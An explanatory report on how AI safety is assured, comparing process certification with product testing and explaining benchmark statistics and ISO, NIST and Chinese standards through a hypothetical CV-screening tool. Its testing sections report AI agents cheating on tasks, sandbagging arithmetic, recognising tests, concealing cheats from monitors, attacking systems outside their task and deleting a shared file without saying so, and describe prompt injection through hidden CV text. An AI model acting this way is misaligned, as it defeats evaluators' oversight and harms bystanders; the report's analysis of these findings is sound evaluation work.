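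The pilot assumed that well-run companies make safer software. One of its stated premises was that consistent and rigorous use of appropriate processes "results in high quality, safe, and effective medical device software", but the FDA did not compare how the products of highly rated and poorly rated companies performed with patients. It found that indicators of whether a company's processes worked over time were more informative than the written procedures alone. An auditor of the CV firm might therefore learn more from two years of complaints and error rates than from its testing policy.

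### Whether the remaining failures are tolerable

No process removes every failure, so somebody has to decide how many are acceptable. The CV firm's director accepted a 27% rate of wrongful rejection, but the rejected applicants might reasonably disagree.

Process evidence is also poorly suited to showing that a particular product meets a numerical limit. *On Software Certification* (Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, 2010) says that a process gives a statistical guarantee over all products. If 95% of the tools made in a certain way are good, a buyer still has to find out whether a particular tool is among the other 5%.

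One response is to claim less than the process seems to justify. In experiments that Guerra and Hinde mention, experts reviewed the assessments of systems and gave their confidence that the systems had reached SIL 2. Because of the uncertainties, they decided to treat the systems as SIL 1. This caution is sensible, but IEC 61508 does not specify how confident an assessor of software should be, so two careful assessors could lower their claims by different amounts given the same evidence.

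Testing the product doesn't settle what is tolerable either. Wassyng and colleagues describe how Canada banned all baby walkers, even though regulators had precise tests for them. The tests had helped show that the walkers met the stated requirements and that the problem was the idea of a baby walker itself.

### Whether to examine the product instead

Wassyng and colleagues use the example of baby walkers to argue that regulators should certify software by evaluating the product itself. To check that a walker is safe, a regulator publishes specific tests, such as how much force it takes to tip the walker over, and runs them. It is very unlikely to evaluate the manufacturer's development process. They find it strange that regulators use generic process standards for the software in a pacemaker, and compare this to trying someone for murder on circumstantial evidence alone. In their view,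 compliance with standards such as ISO 9000 indicates how carefully and competently a company works but shows very little directly about any one of its products.

They also explain why software engineers came to rely on process. Engineers had not agreed on what to measure in software, and nobody can test it completely. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will normally hold nine, but a program that works for the number ten may fail for nine. Assessing the process was easier, and other industries were already doing it.

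Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, is even more dismissive. In his slides for *5 criteria for credibility* (2013), he calls process arguments "delegation" and gives them minimal credibility. His examples include the statement that a team built a system using IEC 61508. A reader who relies on such a statement is trusting that somebody else's work established what the reader wants to know. Jackson adds that process arguments are acceptable for consumers but not for producers. This distinction seems fair. An employer buying the CV tool can't inspect the firm's code, so it has to delegate some of the checking. The firm can examine its own tool and has no good reason to offer only a certificate.

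The case for looking at the product is strong, but a test can only find the problems it covers. Suppose the firm designed its tool to rank applicants the way experienced recruiters had, and those recruiters marked down people with foreign degrees. A test comparing the tool's rankings with theirs would show excellent agreement. A person reviewing the specification might ask why the firm chose those recruiters as its model, and so find a fault that the test could not reveal. Process can also guard against failures too rare to appear in a test. If two people must approve every change to the prompt, one of them may catch a mistake that would affect one application in 50,000.

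Process evidence also helps an assessor decide whether to believe the test results. Habli and colleagues, who accept most of the criticism of process standards, give this as the main reason to keep collecting such evidence. They would ask whether the testers were independent of the designers, worked systematically and recorded which test covered which requirement.

The CV firm's figure of 27% came from 1,000 past applicants. If the developers had already used the same applicants to adjust the tool, the rate for new applicants could be much higher. Readers couldn't tell this from the figure alone, but they might from the firm's records of where the test data came from. Habli and colleagues would therefore use process evidence to support test results, not replace them, and would demand more rigour where an argument relies more heavily on a result.

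Wassyng and colleagues still agree that companies need a good development process, and they want regulators to require certain documents from it. Their most favourable example is the software that shuts down the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario. The regulator licensed the original software after receiving more than 20 large binders of mathematical arguments for its correctness, but ordered a redesign to make the software easier to maintain. The owner and the regulator agreed in advance on what the owner would deliver for the redesign, and the owner built its process around that. The regulator commented on the process but mainly judged the results, and licensing went far more smoothly than the first time.

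### How far a certificate should change a buyer's mind

A certificate is useful evidence to the extent that sound systems are more likely to have one than unsound systems. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 95% of sound CV-screening tools come from certified firms, and that 80% of unsound ones do too. A sound tool is then only about 1.19 times as likely as an unsound one to come from a certified firm (a likelihood ratio of 95/80).

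Out of 1,000 tools, 700 are sound and 300 unsound:

| | Sound | Unsound | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a certified firm | 665 | 240 | 73% |
| From an uncertified firm | 35 | 60 | 37% |

Learning that the firm is certified should raise a buyer's confidence only from 70% to about 73%, whereas learning that it is not certified should lower it to 37%. So the certificate in this example is more useful for identifying firms to avoid than for choosing among the rest.

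The result depends mostly on how many unsound tools come from certified firms. If only 20% did, a certificate would raise the buyer's confidence to about 92%. All four premises affect that share, which will be high if the practices do little, if auditors can't tell who follows them, if they don't suit the product, or if firms can set very lenient targets.

To estimate the real figures, researchers would have to test the products of certified and uncertified firms against the same criteria. The best-known studies of older management standards measured other things. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, were afterwards more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. They also became more likely to report no injuries that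 qualified for workers' compensation, but their total and average injury costs did not change.

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining the environmental standard ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. Both results suggest that certification can accompany real changes in an organisation's behaviour. Neither study measured how often the organisations' products failed, so they are only indirect evidence that a good process indicates a good product.

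A buyer can benefit from a certificate even if certification changes nothing, as long as better firms are more likely to apply for it. But a regulator considering compulsory certification needs studies that show whether it makes firms better. If every firm had to be certified, sound and unsound tools would all come from certified firms, and the likelihood ratio would fall to one. The certificate would then no longer help a buyer choose between two tools, even if the requirement had improved both.

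## What testing a system can show

An employer who doesn't want to rely on a certificate can ask how the CV tool performed in tests. Test results are about the tool itself, so the employer doesn't have to infer that the tool behaves well because the firm is well run. But the results only show how the tool handled certain CVs on certain days, and the employer wants to know how it will handle next year's applicants. Predicting that from test results also relies on assumptions, some of which are harder to check for AI than for most software.

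### The main methods

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so testers can run it on several models and compare them. The CV firm's 1,000 past applicants are a small benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses benchmarks to measure hacking skills. In the tests covered by AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers somewhere in a simulated computer network. A program can check the flag instantly. The main weakness of benchmarks is that developers may train a model on published questions, which raises its score without making it better at anything else. Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps its questions private for this reason, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. As a result, outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good.

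In red-teaming, people or other AI models try to make a system misbehave. In a month-long public competition that AISI and Gray Swan ran in spring 2025, participants succeeded in 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts against 22 models (Gray Swan, 2025). This success rate of about 3.4% does not predict how often the models would fail with ordinary users, because participants chose their inputs to cause failures. In a similar competition in November 2026, participants succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. At the 0.3% rate, someone who made 231 attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

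Human studies measure what people do with a system. The CV firm could randomly split a group of recruiters in two, give both halves the same CVs but only one half the tool's ranking, and compare whom they interview. The firm rated wrongful rejection as a medium risk because recruiters can override the tool, and this study would show whether they do. Such studies are slow and expensive, and recruiters who know they are being studied may read more carefully than usual.

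Field monitoring uses logs, complaints and incident reports from real use. It covers conditions that no tester thought of, but often lacks the total number of uses needed to calculate a failure rate. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaviour by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. An AI classifier rated 121 of the incidents as severe. The project describes them as user reports, not verified events. The collection shows what can go wrong, but it can't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble or how many incidents went unreported.

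### ISO/IEC's standards for testing

ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) helps a team decide what to measure. It extends a general model of software quality to AI systems, with characteristics such as robustness, transparency and people's ability to intervene, but it sets no pass marks.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers how to test AI systems, and much of it is unfinished. In Part 2, ISO (2025) applies an older series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. Testers choose techniques based on a system's risks. In a draft of Part 3, ISO (2026) covers verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation. ISO registered Part 7, on red-teaming, as a project in April 2025. In June 2026, ISO still listed Part 8, on systems that generate text from prompts, at the same early stage, with a working-group draft. Singapore proposed Part 8, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward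 standard for testing genAI systems*.

| Part of ISO/IEC 42119 | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Draft, 2026 |
| 7 | Red-teaming | Early development |
| 8 | Quality of text-generating systems | Early development |

The parts that matter most for language models are therefore the least advanced. SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) presents the series as a companion to ISO/IEC 42001. SGS is a testing and certification company, so it stands to gain from the pairing, but the idea is reasonable. An auditor who finds that the CV firm has a testing procedure could ask whether the firm based it on Part 2. The auditor would not find a maximum acceptable error rate in either document.

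### China's pass marks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025, requires providers to ensure that at least 90% of sampled output contains none of 31 listed risks. It has applied since 1 November 2025 to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The listed risks include incitement to subvert state power, discrimination by gender or health, and breaches of privacy and trade secrets. For sensitive uses such as medical information, they also include seriously inaccurate content.

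An appendix "for reference" describes how to build the tests. The main bank should have at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks related to political content and discrimination and at least 20 for each of the others. A second bank should have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. A third should have at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, religion, gender and health, so that a provider can't do well simply by making the model refuse anything sensitive. Providers should update all three banks at least once a month. According to an online guide by Tech Jacks Solutions, testers draw 300 questions each from the second and third banks, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

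This approach prevents a firm from setting itself a lenient target, as the CV firm did with its 30%. But a model can pass while doing badly on one risk, because the 90% applies to all the risks together. If a tester asked every question in a bank of 2,000, a model could give a discriminatory answer to all 50 questions on gender and still score 97.5%. A sample of 300 is also fairly small. A model that would refuse only 93% of the questions it should refuse has about a one in ten chance of reaching 95% in such a sample.

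The 90% figure also applies to the model's output before any further processing, so it measures the model rather than the service with its filters. The questions are likely to be harder than everyday ones, so a score of 90% does not mean that a tenth of the answers users receive are harmful. Several of the political risks would not count as safety problems in many other countries.

Much of the standard is about process. Providers must assign different people to label data and to review the labels, offer a channel for complaints, and reassess safety after important updates. They may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". To check this, the assessor reads at least 10% of the provider's records, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would. The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, although it supports the government's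 filing and registration of such services. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

### What has to be true for a pass to mean safe use

Suppose the CV tool passes a well-designed test. The employer can infer that the tool is safe to use only with the help of five premises, any of which could be false:

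| Premise | How it could be false for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| The tests cover the conditions of use | The firm tested applications for office jobs, and the employer hires nurses |
| The sample is large enough | Only 12 of the 1,000 applicants mentioned a disability |
| The score measures the harm in question | The score is agreement with past recruiters, who were biased themselves |
| The system behaves in tests as it does in use | The model recognises the sample CVs as a test and follows its instructions more closely |
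| The tested version is the one deployed | The firm changed the prompt a week after the test |

The first of these is largely a matter of description. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes borrowing the "operational design domain" from automated driving. This is a statement of the conditions in which a system is designed to behave properly, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. For the CV tool, it might list the languages, countries and kinds of job. The firm could then sample tests from those conditions, and the employer could see at once that nursing isn't one of the listed jobs. Khlaaf argues that without such limits nobody can properly evaluate the risk of a general-purpose model, because it has too many possible applications.

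Conditions of use also include whether a model works alone or with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Reward hacking is cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat. Most copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected. The behavior carried over to a different problem with no record of earlier submissions, where 70% of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Testing the agents one at a time, however accurately, would have poorly predicted how they would behave in a team.

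### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 2,995 trials without a failure would be just under 5%, and if *p* were higher, the chance would be lower. A tester who sees about 3,000 trials without a failure can therefore be 95% confident, in the usual statistical sense, that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000. In general, the number of failure-free trials needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate the tester wants to rule out.

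To show that a system's failure rate is below 1 in a million, a tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure. But a popular service may handle a million requests in a day, and even at a failure rate of 1 in a million, the chance of at least one failure in that many requests is about 63%. To keep that chance under 5%, (1 − *p*) to the power of a million must be at least 0.95, so the failure rate *p* can be no more than about 5 in 100 million.

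| Claim, at 95% confidence | Highest failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| Failures are rarer than 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |
| The chance of any failure in a million uses is under 5% | About 5 in 100 million | About 58 million |

These numbers apply only if no trial fails. If the tester decides in advance to allow one failure, supporting the first claim takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

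Safety engineers turned to process evidence because of numbers like these. Testers of language models have one advantage, which is that they can generate millions of answers in parallel, but judging the answers is harder. A person who spent a minute on each of 58 million answers would need nearly 500 working years. An automated judge is much faster, but one that wrongly flagged 1 good answer in 1,000 would produce 58,000 false alarms for people to check.

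Sample size matters for common failures too. With 270 wrongful rejections in 1,000, the CV tool's true rate for similar applicants is probably between 24% and 30%, so the firm only just has grounds to claim that it meets its 30% target. The 33% rate in one month might have been due to chance. If the firm checked 100 suitable applicants a month, a tool with a true rate of 27% would reach 33% or more about one month in nine.

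Measuring differences between groups requires even larger samples. Suppose the firm wants to claim that its shortlisting rates for men and women differ by at most three percentage points, and a test finds a difference of two points, with about 35% of each group on the shortlist. To be 95% confident in the claim, the firm would need a sample of about 12,300 men and 12,300 women.

### Why real prompts are not independent draws

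The calculations treat each trial as an independent sample from real use, but test prompts are often variations on a few themes. If the tester writes 30 questions and has a program reword each of them 100 times, the 3,000 prompts provide much less information than 3,000 unrelated ones. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of prompts, *m* is the number in each group, and *ρ* is how similar results within a group are, from 0 to 1. With groups of 100 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 275 independent ones. A test with no failures would then support a failure rate below roughly 1 in 90, rather than 1 in 1,000.

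Failures in real use also come in groups. When someone posts a wording that gets past a model's safeguards, thousands of people can try it the next day. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An average failure rate is a poor guide to the chance of many failures at once, which may be what the operator most needs to know.

Khlaaf raises the more basic objection that mechanical parts wear out at random, whereas software fails because of its design and keeps failing in the same circumstances until somebody changes that design. Khlaaf concludes that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible, and that trying to do so distracts from finding design faults.

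This seems too strong, because the randomness can come from the users. Suppose the CV tool misreads every CV with two columns. The fault is systematic, but two-column CVs arrive unpredictably, so a failure rate is still meaningful for a given group of applicants, though it doesn't carry over to a different group. If most graphic designers use two columns, an employer hiring them would get far worse results than the firm's test suggested, however large the test sample was.

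### Estimating rare failures from fewer trials

Testers can run fewer trials by concentrating on the inputs most likely to cause failures and then correcting for how rare those inputs are. Suppose that 1 real prompt in 10,000 asks about making poisons, and that the failure being tested for can happen only with such prompts. After 3,000 trials on poison questions without a failure, the tester can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for those questions and therefore below 1 in 10 million overall. Supporting the same claim with ordinary prompts would have taken about 30 million trials. The smaller test is enough only if both assumptions are correct. If users can also get instructions for making poison by asking for a detective story, and no tester thought of that, the estimate is wrong by an unknown amount.

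Another method estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to each prompt, instead of only recording whether each answer passed. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated these probabilities, including ones too low to show up in a handful of attempts. They measured how the highest probability rose as they added prompts, and used the trend to forecast what would happen with many more. Their forecasts held up for as many as 1,000 times more prompts than they had tested. However, the method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. It can predict that a user will eventually hit on a bad prompt by chance, but it isn't designed to predict what a determined attacker will invent.

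### What the score measures

Even a large sample from the right conditions is of little use if the score doesn't track what matters. Cheating by models has become a common cause of this problem. AISI counts a model as cheating when it acts outside a task's scope or rules to reach its goal by a shortcut. Every model it checked in its hacking tests tried this at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the testing software. In one test, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert.

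A model that successfully cheats on a test looks more capable than it is. In one form of cheating, which NIST calls "solution contamination", an agent solves a task using information it would not have in the real setting the test imitates. AISI reviews its transcripts by hand to keep cheating out of its published results, and reports that this slows its work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that cheating significantly affected its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

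When testers want to measure cheating itself, a missed cheat makes the model look safer than it is. AISI used an AI monitor to find cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some. Asking the models did not help much, because they did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

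Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting when an agent exploits a loophole. Efroni instead plants loopholes in ordinary computing tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent has used one. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes, though presumably not for others the agent finds.

### Whether models behave differently in tests

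Language models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, whereas safety testing of most products assumes that the product can't. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and had them judge which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people. Newer models have gone further. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives an example. Anthropic found in March 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them.

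There is also evidence that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet read that its developers would remove its mathematical skills if it scored above 50% in arithmetic. It then got 34% of the multiplication problems right, compared with 99% normally. The result shows that models can underperform on purpose, but it does not show how often current models do, because the researchers set up the situation to provoke this and the model is now old.

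Tests can make a model look safer than it is, since it may hide a dangerous skill in a capability test or behave well in a safety test because it notices the test. They can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if it misbehaves because it takes the situation for a game. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this OpenAI model attacked targets outside its task more often than two earlier models did. Another AI had simulated all the surroundings, and the model may have treated some of them as unreal. It would be unwise to dismiss the result for that reason, because AISI ran the test in response to recent cases of models attacking real targets during evaluations.

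More trials do not help with this problem, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test may pass 58 million trials only because it recognised each one.

### Whether the tested version is the one in use

AISI ran that simulation with the filters that normally block hacking turned off, to see what the model would attempt without them. It did the same for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), where it states that the results do not reflect the models' performance in public use. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but the results do not describe the product. Testing the product with its filters on also shows little about what would happen if someone stole the model or found a way around the filters.

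Versions also differ more than their names suggest. Google released three Gemini 4 models within about a week of one another. In Gray Swan's tests, one of them (Neon) cheated in 8.0% of runs and another (Hydrogen) in 18.6%. A company that tested Neon and then switched to Hydrogen to save money would need to test again. The CV firm would also need to test again every time its supplier updates the model, and it may not hear about every update.

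### Gray Swan's cheating results

Gray Swan launched its public tracker in December 2026, with 17 benchmarks. The reward hacking benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks with an opportunity to cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a task in which the agent has to free up space in a shared file store. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

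| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The results in this table could not have been predicted from the companies' certificates. Google and Anthropic hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, while OpenAI, whose model did best, lists none. It is more revealing that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon. An assessor who examined only how Google manages AI would probably have missed this difference.

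The measured rates are imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, though chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, which helps measure how consistently a model behaves in that scenario but adds little information about other tasks. Gray Swan did not draw its 25 scenarios at random from all the work people give to agents. Even if it had, and a model had never cheated in any of them, a tester could be 95% confident only that the model cheats on fewer than about 11% of such tasks.

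A model that rarely cheats may still be weak in other ways. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, according to Faisal. This matters for the CV firm because an applicant could add a line in white text telling the model to rank them first. The tracker could help the firm decide which models to try, but none of its benchmarks covers ranking job applicants, and Gray Swan tested the models without the firm's prompt.

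Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and some of those developers' models are on the list.

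## How NIST guidance combines risk management and measurement

NIST publishes guidance on both managing organisations that build AI and testing the AI systems they build. It is a measurement agency in the US Department of Commerce and does not regulate AI companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework, *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), is mostly about process. NIST has since published more technical documents on testing, most of them still drafts, and one of its centres also tests models.

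### The four functions

NIST divides the framework into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and divides these into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome for the organisation to achieve.

Govern covers policies, roles, training and dealings with suppliers across the whole organisation. Its first subcategory, Govern 1.1, reads "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented." The CV firm could meet it by listing the employment and data-protection laws that apply to its tool and naming someone to keep the list up to date. Nothing in Govern requires an organisation to measure how a product behaves.

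Under the map function, a team describes one system and its setting: what the system is for, who will use it, whom it could harm and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. Much of this overlaps with the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001.

Under the measure function, the team chooses metrics, tests the system and tracks its risks in use. Measure 2.5 begins "The AI system to be deployed is demonstrated to be valid and reliable." The organisation should also document how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development. If the CV firm has tested its system only on applications for office jobs, it should tell an employer who hires nurses about that limit.

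Under the manage function, the organisation uses these findings to decide whether to release the system, which risks to treat first and how to respond to incidents. It also needs a way to switch off a system that does not behave as intended.

The framework therefore calls for both kinds of evidence, but in unequal amounts. Most of the evidence about behaviour comes from one category of the measure function, whose 13 subcategories include safety, security, privacy and bias. An organisation can often achieve the outcome described in one of these subcategories even if its system performs badly. Measure 2.11, for example, calls for fairness and bias to be evaluated and the results documented. A report that the CV tool shortlisted 38% of the men and 31% of the women would meet this. The firm decides whether a gap of seven points is acceptable under the manage function.

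### What a claim to follow the framework means

NIST does not offer a certificate for the framework. Certifiers need requirements that an organisation either meets or does not, but NIST wrote the subcategories as options from which organisations choose what suits them. NIST also does not set a level of acceptable risk. It advises organisations to stop developing or deploying a system whose risks are unacceptable, but in most cases they decide for themselves what is unacceptable.

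A firm can honestly claim to follow the framework whether it has adopted five subcategories or worked through all 72 and kept evidence for each. A consultant could check the claim, but would first have to agree with the firm on what to check. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets a firm set its own targets, but it contains compulsory clauses that the firm can fail to meet.

A firm's claim that it follows NIST's framework mostly shows that it is aware of the framework, and some US state laws give companies a legal incentive to make the claim. A buyer can learn more by asking for the firm's profile, NIST's term for a version of the framework adapted to a particular use. A good profile would list the subcategories the firm chose, its risk tolerance and its test results.

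### What the Generative AI Profile adds

NIST also writes profiles itself. It finalised the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) in July 2024, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The profile lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens, such as confidently stated falsehoods and help with making chemical or biological weapons. It suggests just over 200 actions, each linked to a subcategory of the main framework.

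Many of these actions concern testing. Under Measure 2.5, NIST advises organisations not to infer a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests. Passing a professional exam written for people does not show that a model can do the profession's work, and attempts to break a model's safeguards may provide little evidence of how reliable it is in ordinary use. The CV firm should therefore give little weight to its supplier's model passing an exam in human resources.

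Another of the 12 risks concerns components from other companies, such as the model inside the CV tool. The profile is more specific than the framework about what to test, but neither sets pass marks.

### The revision

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST (2026) still listed the task in slides from March 2026. AI Era's online guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, reported finding no draft by April, and NIST states on its website that a revised version is in progress. Organisations therefore still use version 1.0.

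The instruction clearly affects a category under the Govern function that prioritizes workforce diversity. It does not mention bias in AI systems, so the subcategory on fairness could remain, though NIST might reword it. Companies can still test for issues that voluntary guidance no longer covers, but those that build their test plans from the framework may no longer think to do so.

### NIST's documents on testing

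| Document | Subject | Latest public version |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of general-purpose models | Second draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | First draft, January 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmarks | Published February 2026 |
| AI 200-2 | Designing an evaluation | First draft, August 2026 |
| AI 300-1 | Public documentation (a "zero draft") | First draft, July 2026 |
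| No number yet | Testing in general (a "zero draft") | Outline, July 2025 |
| SP 2400-801 | How much a model helps its users | First draft, November 2026 |

AI 800-2 is for the technical staff who run benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, groups its voluntary practices into three successive stages: defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

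The most useful recommendation is probably the first, which is to choose the objective before the benchmark. Suppose the CV firm wants to know whether a new model will wrongly reject fewer nurses. It should write down that objective, then look for a test with nursing applications and a reliable record of which applicants were suitable. If it starts with a popular benchmark of general reasoning because the software is free, it will get a precise score that doesn't measure wrongful rejections. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, and suggests that they are most useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

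Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy alone is not enough for judging AI agents, and points to the researchers' own work on reliability. An agent that completes 80% of tasks on average is much less useful if nobody can predict which tasks it will complete. The NIST draft already has some influence abroad. For the special problems of testing agents, a guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, refers readers to AI 800-2.

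### How to report uncertainty

AI 800-3 explains what a benchmark score estimates, which most benchmark reports don't specify. NIST's summary of the document, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The best estimate of both may be the same number, but the uncertainty is different.

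Suppose a test has *n* questions and the model attempts each one *K* times. Let *W* be the average variance of the results on a single question, which comes from the model's own inconsistency. Let *B* be the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, which comes from some questions being harder than others. The standard errors are then:

- for benchmark accuracy, √(*W* / *nK*)
- for generalized accuracy, √((*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*)

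A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. For example, a model might take a 200-question test with a 95% chance of answering each of 150 questions correctly and a 15% chance on each of the other 50. Its expected score is then 75%, *W* is 0.0675 and *B* is 0.12.

| Attempts per question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
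|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.6 points | ±6.0 points |
| 10 | ±1.1 points | ±4.9 points |
| 100 | ±0.4 points | ±4.8 points |

Having a model answer the same questions more times makes its measured accuracy on that test almost exact, but barely improves the prediction of its accuracy on new questions. Halving the margin of error for new questions takes about four times as many test questions. A developer who reports 75% ± 0.4 may have calculated correctly and still mislead a customer, who normally wants to know how the model will do on new questions. NIST advises evaluators to state which accuracy they mean, and notes that two models can differ significantly in accuracy on the test but not in predicted accuracy on new questions.

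NIST also demonstrates a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the evaluator assumes that

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The evaluator treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates everything together. NIST tried this kind of method on 22 models and three well-known benchmarks. It gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simpler methods, with narrower intervals. The price is more assumptions, although evaluators can check some of them against the data.

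The method also revealed patterns that average scores don't show. On one benchmark of science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. On another benchmark, a set of models averaged about 83% on both a task about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy task, their results on any one penguin question were more consistent, but their success varied more between questions.

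The same distinction matters for the CV tool, which wrongly rejects 27% of suitable applicants. Every suitable applicant might have a 27% chance of rejection each time, or the tool might always reject the same 27%, who would then lose out at every employer that uses it. The firm could find out which by running each CV through the tool several times.

A confidence interval of this kind accounts only for chance, not for cheating or for a model that recognises the test. It is also often unclear which other questions count as similar.

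### The guidance on misuse

The second draft of AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), covers general-purpose models that people could misuse, for example to develop weapons or attack computer networks. Its objectives are for developers to anticipate misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, release the model only if they have the risk under control, monitor for misuse after release, and be open about these steps. These objectives mix process and measurement more evenly than the main framework does, because the decision to release depends on a measurement.

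The guidance recommends that developers leave a margin of safety between the risk they estimate and the most they are willing to tolerate, with a larger margin where the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain. Developers set the limit themselves. Suppose one decides not to release a model that solves more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. In a test of 140 tasks the model solves 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 21%. The score is under the limit, but the interval extends above it, and a skilled attacker might get more out of the model than the testers did. A cautious developer would add safeguards or test further.

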